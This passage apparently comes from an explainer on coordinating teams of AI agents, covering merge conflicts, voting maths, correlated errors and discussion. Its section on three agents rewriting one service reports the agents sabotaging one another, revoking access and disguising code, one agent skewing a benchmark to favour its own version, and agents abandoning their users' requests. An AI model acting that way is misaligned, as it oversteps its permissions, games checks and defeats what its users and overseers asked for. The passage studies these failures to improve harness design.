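If q is 2%, that is 83% in a team of 10 but only 20% in a team of 80. A large team therefore has to either make q very small by keeping its agents from changing the same files and systems, or get good at resolving clashes.

### Locks, branches, merges and task tables

Programmers had this problem long before AI agents did, and most harnesses borrow their remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | What it costs |
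| :- | :- | :- |
| Lock | An agent reserves a file, and the others wait until it is free | Waiting time, and a blocked file if the agent crashes |
| Separate branches | Each agent edits its own copy of the project | Clashes stay hidden until the copies come together |
| Merge step | Software combines the copies and flags lines that two agents changed | Someone has to resolve the flagged lines and test the result |
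| Task table | Agents claim jobs in a shared list before they start | Abandoned claims, and no protection when two different jobs touch one file |

A lock prevents lost updates completely, but it makes agents take turns. If each agent needs a file for ten minutes, at most six agents an hour can change it, however many are on the team. Two agents can also block each other permanently if each holds a file that the other needs. Harnesses usually limit the damage by letting locks expire.

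Branches let everyone work at once and resolve conflicts later. Git, the standard program for managing versions of code, merges two branches automatically if they changed different lines. In the online shop, it would either keep both the tax and the shipping or flag the lines for someone to sort out. It would also merge the change to cents with the invoice page without flagging a problem, because it compares the text of the code, not what the code does. Only a test that calculates an actual invoice would reveal the mistake. If the team tests every merge separately and each test run takes five minutes, it can merge only 12 changes an hour. Testing several changes together is faster, but when the test fails, someone has to work out which change caused it.

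A task table prevents duplicated work if the software checks and claims a job in a single operation. Otherwise, two agents can both read that a job is free and write their names next to it, which is the lost update problem again. Databases solve this with transactions, groups of operations that take effect together or not at all.

### Up to eighty agents build a game

Anthropic's August 2026 study included a harder test of coordination than the bug hunt. Teams of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each team used one of five Claude models. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository.

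All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed that suited people, their interfaces made little sense and they were very hard to learn. The researchers tried three prompts, but the choice of prompt made little difference. One told the agents only to form teams and cooperate, another specified the kinds of teams, such as core programming and play testing, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive.

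The models differed much more in how they shared the code. Agents open a pull request to have their branch added to the main version, and the researchers counted how many the team had merged by the end. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the merged share fell steeply as teams grew. With 80 agents, the Opus 4.6 team opened 980 pull requests, one every 44 seconds, and the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876, but both teams left most of them unfinished. Changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

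Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but a second measure, called code sharing, suggests how they managed it. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers took the proportion that other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger share. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is

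(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

An agent scores 0 if it never touches a file that others work on. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent wrote nearly all of its own files, so it had few conflicts to resolve. In the formula for clashes, these models made q small but did not become noticeably better at working on the same code.

Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its requests while also working on shared files. Its code sharing was high only by comparison, since sharing stayed low for every model, according to the study's description of the chart. Neither measure reflects quality, and Sonnet 5's games were also poor.

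Keeping agents in separate files is often sensible, but it can cause them to duplicate work, as it did in the September formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Twenty thousand requests for every job

Agents can also interfere with one another without editing anything. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

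Each agent had a reason to do this, because an agent that asks more often than the others is more likely to be first when a place becomes free. Once they all do it, the advantage disappears and the requests use up the capacity. This is especially likely to happen with agents based on the same model, because they tend to arrive at the same strategy.

The researchers suggest a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but they expect its success to depend on the agents' prompts and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Ordinary software can coordinate agents without relying on that inclination. For example, a queue can give each agent a number and notify it when its turn comes, or refuse more than one request a minute from any agent.

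Software can also remove duplicate requests. Abnormal AI, an email security company, has agents investigate suspicious messages, and the same message often reaches many employees of one customer. According to the company's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, a request about a message that an agent is already investigating joins that investigation and waits for its result. If the investigation is over, the harness reuses the result. It did so about 1.04 million times between 30 August and 28 October 2026, or roughly 17,000 times a day. The agents did not need information about one another.

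### Three agents, three programming languages

A queue can divide capacity fairly among agents, but it can't resolve a conflict over the goal of their work. Anthropic tested this kind of conflict in a scenario based on something it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model were each told to rewrite the same Python service on a shared machine, each in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

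Each agent repeatedly found its finished work gone. Agents based on every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own changes. They shut down one another's programs, revoked one another's access and disguised their own code so that the others would leave it alone. Some reasoned that such steps could harm real colleagues, and others gave up and let a rival win.

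The researchers sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one withdrew, all the agents agreed on a truce, or the agents settled nothing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often left messages explaining the conflict, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

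The 98% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access. On a live service, the lockout could have caused an outage by then. Agents that reached a truce also didn't always leave the decision to a person. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

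Separate branches would have let all three agents finish, but only one version could run the service. Somebody had to choose which one, and the agents had no way of knowing whose instructions took priority. The harness could at least have stopped them from sabotaging one another. They could lock one another out because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. If only one approved program had been allowed to replace the live version, the second agent's attempt would have been refused, and that refusal would have been a much better reason to contact a person than a service that kept changing languages.

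Instructions also conflict in milder ways when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

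The remedies also depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, the researchers blocked each agent from placing the order until it had read its messages, which rescued more failed orders than running them again. This block is a small piece of software that makes an agent look at the current state before it changes anything. A version check would similarly have stopped the second agent from saving its old copy of the price file.

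### A thousand agents and one proof

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a much larger team had shared its work successfully. A thousand agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the September run. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

Martin and colleagues gave the team 60 statements to prove in Lean, the theorem itself and 59 milestones towards it. They made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The lead had to divide the work, and the helpers were to ask it if an assignment was unclear. The researchers imposed no other organisation, and none of them directed the proof.

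The agents used Git and an ordinary database instead of the September run's platform. Each agent worked on its own branch in its own virtual machine, without internet access, and asked to merge its finished proofs into the main version, where a grader checked them. The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Its transactions could handle writes from all 1,000 agents at once.

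The lead decided how to use this equipment. It spent the first ten minutes setting up five tables, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and completed work, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an account by the Russian technology site iXBT. The lead then put 16 or 17 helpers on each statement.

After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The helpers judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead postponed those and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the hard statements, helpers increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for the lead. In a team of 1,000, helpers would soon be held up if the lead had to approve every assignment.

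The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof depends on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. Once the team had proved nearly everything else, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to the theorem. They kept dividing pieces that were too large into smaller ones that several agents could prove at the same time, which produced a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished the theorem after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the full proof 18 minutes later.

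Although no researcher directed the proof, the team had help. It received the 60 statements, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical approach and 47 lemmas that the September agents had already proved. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lead would have kept going without them.

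Martin and colleagues, who call the run a toy experiment, also report problems with earlier, smaller teams. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The remedy was to give each agent its own machine, so that one agent's changes could affect the others only through the repository and the database. A classifier also checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

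### Why a proof is easier to share than a game

The Fermat agents had one goal, a visible record of who was doing what, and an exact check on every contribution. The agents fighting over a programming language had incompatible goals and at first had no information about one another. The agents using the job queue were each trying to get their own jobs accepted and couldn't see or agree on whose turn it was.

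The game teams are a more informative comparison because they had a common goal and a place to coordinate. A forum is a weaker record than a task table because an agent has to read through posts to find out whether a job is free. The larger difference is probably that software can confirm that a game starts but not that anyone would want to play it, so a team can merge every change and still have a bad game.

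Besides rejecting mistakes, Lean limits how much one agent's work can disrupt another's. A lemma's statement records exactly what other proofs may rely on, so an agent can replace a long proof of the lemma with a shorter one without affecting anything built on it. If an agent uses the lemma for something it doesn't state, Lean rejects the proof. The online shop had no comparable check between the price function and the invoice page, so the change from dollars to cents went through. The Fermat team also already had its definitions when it started, so its agents didn't have to agree on what the words in the statements meant.

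These conditions still don't guarantee success. The Chinese technology column 拆机笔记 (2026) reports in *AI30小时搞定费马大定理形式化，学数学还有用吗？* that a team of 1,000 agents using Claude Opus 5.5 had completed only 26% of the same task after 18 hours and then largely stalled. This result and the differences between models in the game experiment suggest that a good harness lets a capable model use a large team but can't make up for a lack of capability.

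Large teams can also build ordinary software, whose parts depend on one another in more ways than theorems do. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The operating system starts on a laptop and has drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, as well as file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

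An operating system suits a team of agents better than a game does because software can test many of its parts exactly. For example, a test can write a file to the disk, read it back and check that the contents match. The C compiler that Carlini's 16 agents wrote in a shared codebase suited a team for much the same reason. But passing such tests is weaker evidence than a proof that Lean accepts, because the tests cover only the cases the agents thought of. A file may save correctly when one program writes it but lose half its contents when two programs write it at the same moment, and the agents may not have tested for that.

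## Voting among several attempts

Voting depends on giving multiple agents the same job, which teams that share a codebase try to avoid. The harness keeps the most common answer, so it needs no judge or exact check. How much this helps depends on how often the attempts are right and how often they are wrong together.

### Five votes on one question

Suppose that five attempts at a yes-or-no question are each right with probability p, and that none of them affects the others. The majority is right when three, four or five attempts are right, which has the probability

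10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five attempts are right. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting lowers a poor agent's accuracy.

| Number of votes | Each vote right 70% of the time | Each vote right 40% of the time |
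| -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |

The dividing line is at 50% only when there are two possible answers. If 40% of attempts report the right price for a laptop and the rest scatter over many wrong prices, a large vote will pick the right price. But if 45% of attempts leave out the sales tax in the same way, the vote will pick that wrong price. With enough votes, the harness ends up with the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

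Voting selects the most common answer, which is often wrong on hard questions. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting lowered a model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 70.0% to 56.7%, and attributes the drop to problems on which most sampled answers were wrong. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to four problems, and chance may explain part of it.

### When the votes share mistakes

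Now suppose that half the time all five attempts repeat one shared answer, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they are independent. The majority is then right

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77%

of the time, so the shared answers have cost half the gain. More votes would not win it back, because even an unlimited number would be right only 85% of the time.

The usual measure of this problem is **ρ** (rho), the correlation between two attempts' errors. To calculate it, score each attempt 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate the scores of two attempts across many questions. ρ is 0 if one attempt's failure says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. In the example it is 0.5. The **effective number of votes** among n attempts is

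n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five votes with a ρ of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more votes can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

The formula comes from survey statistics and gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual votes. It assumes all the votes are equally accurate and every pair has the same ρ. It is only a rough guide for majority votes. The five votes in the example count as 1.7 independent votes, but their majority is right almost as often as the majority of three independent votes. The formula also doesn't account for how accurate the votes are, so five independent votes that are each right 40% of the time still count as five.

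*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) explains that when all the votes come from one model, ρ mostly reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. For example, two models can both be right 70% of the time but have different values of ρ. If the first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, its ρ is 0 and a large vote would almost always be right. If the second always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, its ρ is 1 and voting gains nothing. Real agents often resemble the second model, as METR's repeated runs showed for software tasks.

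Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and found an average ρ of 0.78. For 11 of the models, going from one vote to 30 changed accuracy by at most a point. The other two, which reasoned before they answered, gained 2.8 and 7.2 points. Since the prompts told models to answer first and explain afterwards, the results probably understate how much voting can help current reasoning models. A vote can also miss a correct answer that is among the attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single attempt was right 34% of the time, but at least one of 30 attempts was right on 54% of the problems.

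### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed, which means that upgrading every voter can make their errors more alike.

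Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement on a wrong option with how often other models choose that option. This correction helps researchers judge whether two models are related, but a harness that counts votes gets the wrong answer whether the models agree because they are related or because the option is plausible.

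Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Newer models still fail on some of the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on about 3% of questions, every model in a group of 15 frontier models was wrong. If 15 independent models each failed on a fifth of the questions, they would all fail on about three questions in 100 billion. The actual rate was also far higher than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict, so every voter can fail on a small group of questions even when ρ is moderate. The estimate is based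 on only 22 questions that every model got wrong, from two tests.

Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Three forecasts with errors that correlated are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If the correlation is 0.2, three human forecasts would be worth about 2.1 independent ones.

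### Identical agents, identical choices

Copies of one model can make the same choices even when they have almost unlimited freedom. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents had to make something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then failed in similar ways.

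When copies of one model vote, a large majority mainly reflects that model's tendencies. If those 30 agents had voted on a branch name, "mvp-game-loop" would have won easily without being any better than the alternatives. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and are not all Claude.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million estimates from 15 open models, on questions whose answers can only be estimated. They measured errors in powers of ten. Thirty estimates from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by 1.7%. If the estimates had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Every model tended to overestimate small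 quantities and underestimate large ones, and averaging doesn't remove this shared bias.

### Voting at every step

Voting can be extremely effective when the mistakes are mostly random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that made an error on one move in a thousand would have almost no chance of finishing.

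The researchers gave every move to a new model call, which received the strategy, the previous move and the positions of all the disks. It returned the next move and the new positions. The harness repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning positions on to the next step. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

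1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Lead required | Votes wrong 1% of the time | Votes wrong 0.1% of the time |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even by 2025 standards. Its calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the team had evidence for this from two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, in which no step went wrong both times. The harness also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both problems often appeared when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

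One step still took 18 votes. In the published samples, the wrong answers came from reading a stack upside down, which made disk 14 look like the top disk when it was at the bottom. Two of these samples proposed the same illegal move but wrote down the new positions differently, so the harness counted them as separate answers. The exact comparison split the votes for a wrong move here, but it could just as easily split the votes for a correct one.

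The method depends on small steps with short answers. If a model is right on 99% of moves and each vote covers 1,000 moves, only about one sample in 23,000 gets the whole sequence right. By the paper's cost formula, the full task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per vote. Each step also has to pass on everything the next one needs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that over a million steps, the chance of losing something in a handover must be around one in a million or lower, however good the voting is. Passing on the complete disk positions meets this requirement, but passing on a summary of a market study would not.

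Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. A short ordinary program can solve the puzzle too. The experiment shows that voting can correct random slips in carrying out a known procedure, but not that models can find the procedure by voting. In a preliminary test on multiplication, agents divided each problem themselves and voted on how to divide it, and the system solved every five-digit problem.

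### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get similar reliability in office work such as checking invoices. The method divides a job into small actions, has several models attempt each one, and groups similar answers before counting them. It starts with five votes and adds more, up to 13, when the result is close. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million, which the paper reports meeting with models that are wrong 5% of the time.

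That figure comes from the formula for independent votes in the paper's appendix, not from counting errors, since measuring such a low rate would take millions of graded actions. For 13 votes, the formula gives about one error per million, so 3.4 per million is a target that 13 votes would meet if every error were independent.

They aren't independent even by the paper's own estimate, which puts ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. Its formula for correlated errors works like the example of five shared answers: in a share ρ of cases, all the votes are right or wrong together. The error rate is then at least

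0.08 × 5% = 0.4%

or 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system can tolerate a ρ of up to 0.99, because of a mistake in the algebra. Solved correctly, the formula allows a ρ of only about 0.00005 with 13 votes.

An error rate of 0.4% would still be a twelvefold improvement on 5%. In one of the paper's examples, the vote overrules an agent that added up a column wrongly, and the design may well be useful for slips like that. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct a bias that all the models share. If an invoice leaves out a charge, 13 agents reading it can all miss the omission.

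### What makes votes usefully different

Telling each voter to approach the problem differently did not help on a set of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem and took a weighted vote. With identical prompts, it solved 39.3 problems on average. Mixing in prompts such as "work backwards" gave between 38 and 40, with no clear gain because the alternative prompts were weaker on their own. Switching to a smaller model lowered the score by eight problems, far more than any change of prompt raised or lowered it.

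More randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't reliably help either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased it for one model, ρ fell and more questions had at least one right answer among the 30, but the vote did no better because most of the extra variety was in wrong answers.

Mixing different models adds more variety, but a weak model's vote counts as much as a strong one's. In the same study, the best mix of five models had a ρ of 0.37 and scored 83.2%, which was 22 points above its average member but below its strongest member's 86.8%. The evidence on estimates conflicts. Five small models together did better than the best of them alone in this study, but in the pair's later, larger study, no mixture significantly beat the best team built from one model.

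Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used 174,384 approve-or-reject decisions by 28 models to calculate how accurate such votes can become. They estimated the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err, which is a different quantity from ρ. The median was 1.00 for repeated samples of one model, and the average was about 0.6 for open models from different families. At a correlation of 0.6, if each model is right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of models.

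A developer can also choose a threshold other than a simple majority, such as requiring all five agents to approve a payment before it is made. In Li and Hai's tests, accounting for how serious each kind of mistake is reduced losses by about 13%, and also modelling the correlations brought the reduction to 16%.

If several voters are near-copies, they can outvote the rest. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each model family one vote. This helps when one family is much larger than the others and its members make the same mistakes, but it throws away information when their mistakes differ. Family names are an imperfect guide to which models fail together, since Li and Hai found no clear extra correlation within families after allowing for ability. It is safer to measure how often the voters fail together on questions with known answers.

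Different information probably helps more than different wording. A search tool helped the debating agents in Pitre and colleagues' study more than extra agents did, and Anthropic's two bug hunts, which had different assignments, each found bugs that the other missed. Neither experiment tested a vote directly. In the laptop order, for example, five agents reading the same product page will all report a price without tax, while a sixth that opens the checkout page can report the total. The harness then has to give that total priority, because the other five agents would outvote the sixth. Letting the agents discuss the price first could expose the difference, but it could also make them copy one another.

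### Answers that software cannot count

Voting also requires matching answers, but two good market reports will never be identical, and two working programs can share hardly any code. In *DIANOIA*, voting among five samples improved results by only 2.0 points on short programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

The Six Sigma Agent tries to get around this by grouping answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same. But "the price includes tax" and "the price excludes tax" are also similar, and a harness that groups them will count a disagreement as agreement. For programs, a better test is whether they behave the same way when run on the same inputs. A developer who needs one complete report can have a judge choose among several attempts (best-of-N) instead of counting them.

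Another option is to vote on the parts of an answer, as Claude Code's research command does with individual claims. The winning parts may not fit together, however. Suppose three agents each report a laptop's price, shipping and total:

| | Price | Shipping | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Agent A | $900 | $20 | $920 |
| Agent B | $900 | $40 | $940 |
| Agent C | $920 | $20 | $940 |
| Majority | $900 | $20 | $940 |

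Each agent's figures add up, but the figures chosen by majority vote do not. Ordinary software can catch this by adding the price and shipping. It can't check a written report this way, where one claim may depend on another implicitly.

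## Discussion between agents, and what they believe from others and from web pages

If one agent opens the checkout page and five others read only the product page, a discussion lets the first agent explain why it found a higher price. But the other five can also persuade it to abandon its correct answer.

### How discussion differs from voting

Agents in a discussion usually spend a few rounds revising their answers before the harness takes a vote, unless they already agree.

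Whether this beats an immediate vote depends on who persuades whom. Suppose 70% of the agents start with the right answer to a yes-or-no question. In one round, a share c of the wrong agents switch to the right answer, and a share w of the right agents switch to the wrong one. The share of right agents becomes

0.7 + 0.3c − 0.7w

This is an improvement only if c is more than 7/3 times w, so the wrong agents must be more than twice as likely as the right ones to change their answers. If 30% of the wrong agents and 10% of the right ones switch, the share of right agents rises only from 70% to 72%.

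Discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, which removes much of the benefit of voting. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they instead talk until all five adopt one agent's answer, and each agent's answer is equally likely to be adopted, the team is right 70% of the time. Its unanimous answer is exactly as reliable as a three-to-two vote among independent agents, although it looks much more convincing.

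When agents debate and then vote, nearly all of the gain comes from the vote, according to *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), as cited in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026).

### Facts that only one agent has

Voting alone cannot answer some questions. Suppose four agents have to choose between two flats. All four know three advantages of flat A. Flat B has four equally important advantages, but each agent knows only one of them. Every agent counts three points against one and votes for A. If they pooled their facts, they would count four points against three and choose B.

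Anthropic's August 2026 study used a design that psychologists call a hidden profile, in which the facts that all group members share favour the wrong option and the decisive facts are spread among them. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios about hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. In 400 runs per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents. Groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

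A vote without discussion would presumably have gone wrong in almost every run, so discussion helped, but most models still did worse than a coin toss. To get the answer right, an agent has to mention the fact that only it knows and insist on it, and the others have to give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. Human groups have the same difficulty because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

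The single agent's near-perfect score suggests that the harness could have each agent list its facts before any agent states a preference, then give the complete list to one agent to decide. This works as long as the list fits in one context window.

### When one informant lies

Giving more weight to a lone source is dangerous if that source is lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than models, that reported on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

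The agent could in principle identify the lying scout, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. But accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy an agent could reach if it knew who was lying.

Making agents more or less trusting in general cannot fix both problems. Suppose an agent believes any lone claim with probability t, wherever it comes from. The agent is right with probability t when the claim is the decisive fact in a hidden profile, and with probability 1 − t when it is the scout's lie. These add up to 100%, so raising t from 30% to 80% improves the hidden profile score from 30% to 80% but lowers the score on the other test from 70% to 20%.

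An agent can do well on both tests only if it has a reason to treat the two claims differently. In the hidden profile, nobody else was in a position to know the decisive fact, whereas the lying scout contradicted others that had seen the same road. Anthropic's comparison policy used this difference by ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so improving at one doesn't have to make a model worse at the other.

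People also rely on institutions to decide whom to believe. Anthropic mentions courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and notes that agents have no reputation to lose. A harness could make up for this a little by recording which sources' claims later turned out to be wrong.

### Teams that average away their expert

Knowing whom to trust may not be enough. Pappu and colleagues, from Stanford, Emory and Apple, gave teams of four agents a classic psychology exercise in which the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be for survival after a crash landing on the moon. The score is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking, so lower is better. One agent in each team received NASA's reasoning about every item. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted.

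The teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's when the researchers didn't tell them which agent was the expert, and 82% higher when they did. Each figure is uncertain by about 12 points, so there is no real difference between them. On a similar exercise about a fire at sea, the figures were 56% and 59%. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one run, the expert explained that a portable heater would be of little use, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in suits that control their temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed a compromise that moved the heater up to about eighth place. Across the moon transcripts, more compromise was associated with a larger gap between team and expert (a correlation of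 0.55), and more deference to the expert with a smaller gap (−0.44). The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable contributes to this, but they didn't test it.

Simple averaging has the same effect. If the expert is exactly right about an item and everyone else places it six positions too high, the average of n agents is wrong by

6 × (n − 1) / n

places, which is 3 in a team of two, 4.5 in a team of four and 5.25 in a team of eight. The real teams also fell further behind their expert as they grew from two to eight.

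Averaging has the advantage of limiting the damage one agent can do, just as it limits how much an expert can help. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking and gave it the worst possible answer, the team did hardly any worse. In a team of four, an agent whose ranking is eight places off shifts the average by only two places.

These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are both small, old models. For harder questions, the researchers built teams that included models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave these teams 100 questions from each of five standard tests.

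| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one agent right |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

In the paper's own results, teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short when they did not know who their expert was, and 3.7% to 24.2% short when they did. The paper's headline result mistakenly gives the first range as how far teams fall short of their expert even when they know who it is. That range comes from comparing the "Discussion" column with the last column, which assumes that the team always picks an agent with the right answer. The second range comes from the same calculation.

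The researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which agents had answered it correctly, which no product can do. For a developer, the more useful comparison is between a team and the best single model. Discussion without a named expert scored lower than the best single model on all five tests, by 10.5 points on MATH-500 and by two points or less on the others. It beat voting on all five, a more favourable result for discussion than Choi's, but each test had only 100 questions, so chance could explain most of these gains. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where discussion doubled the score.

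### How one error spreads

Many teams don't stop to vote. Agents simply build on what they read, so a false statement can pass from one to the next. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. It follows a single false claim and has three ingredients:

- β (beta) is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in a given round after reading it in one other agent's message.
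- δ (delta) is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it again in a given round, for example after checking a source.
- A is a table of who reads whom. Its entry for agents i and j is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if not.

While few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies their expected number by roughly

1 − δ + βρ(A)

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute terms. It measures how strongly the connections feed a claim back into the team, and it has nothing to do with the correlation ρ between votes. The claim spreads if the factor is above 1, which means that

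βρ(A) > δ

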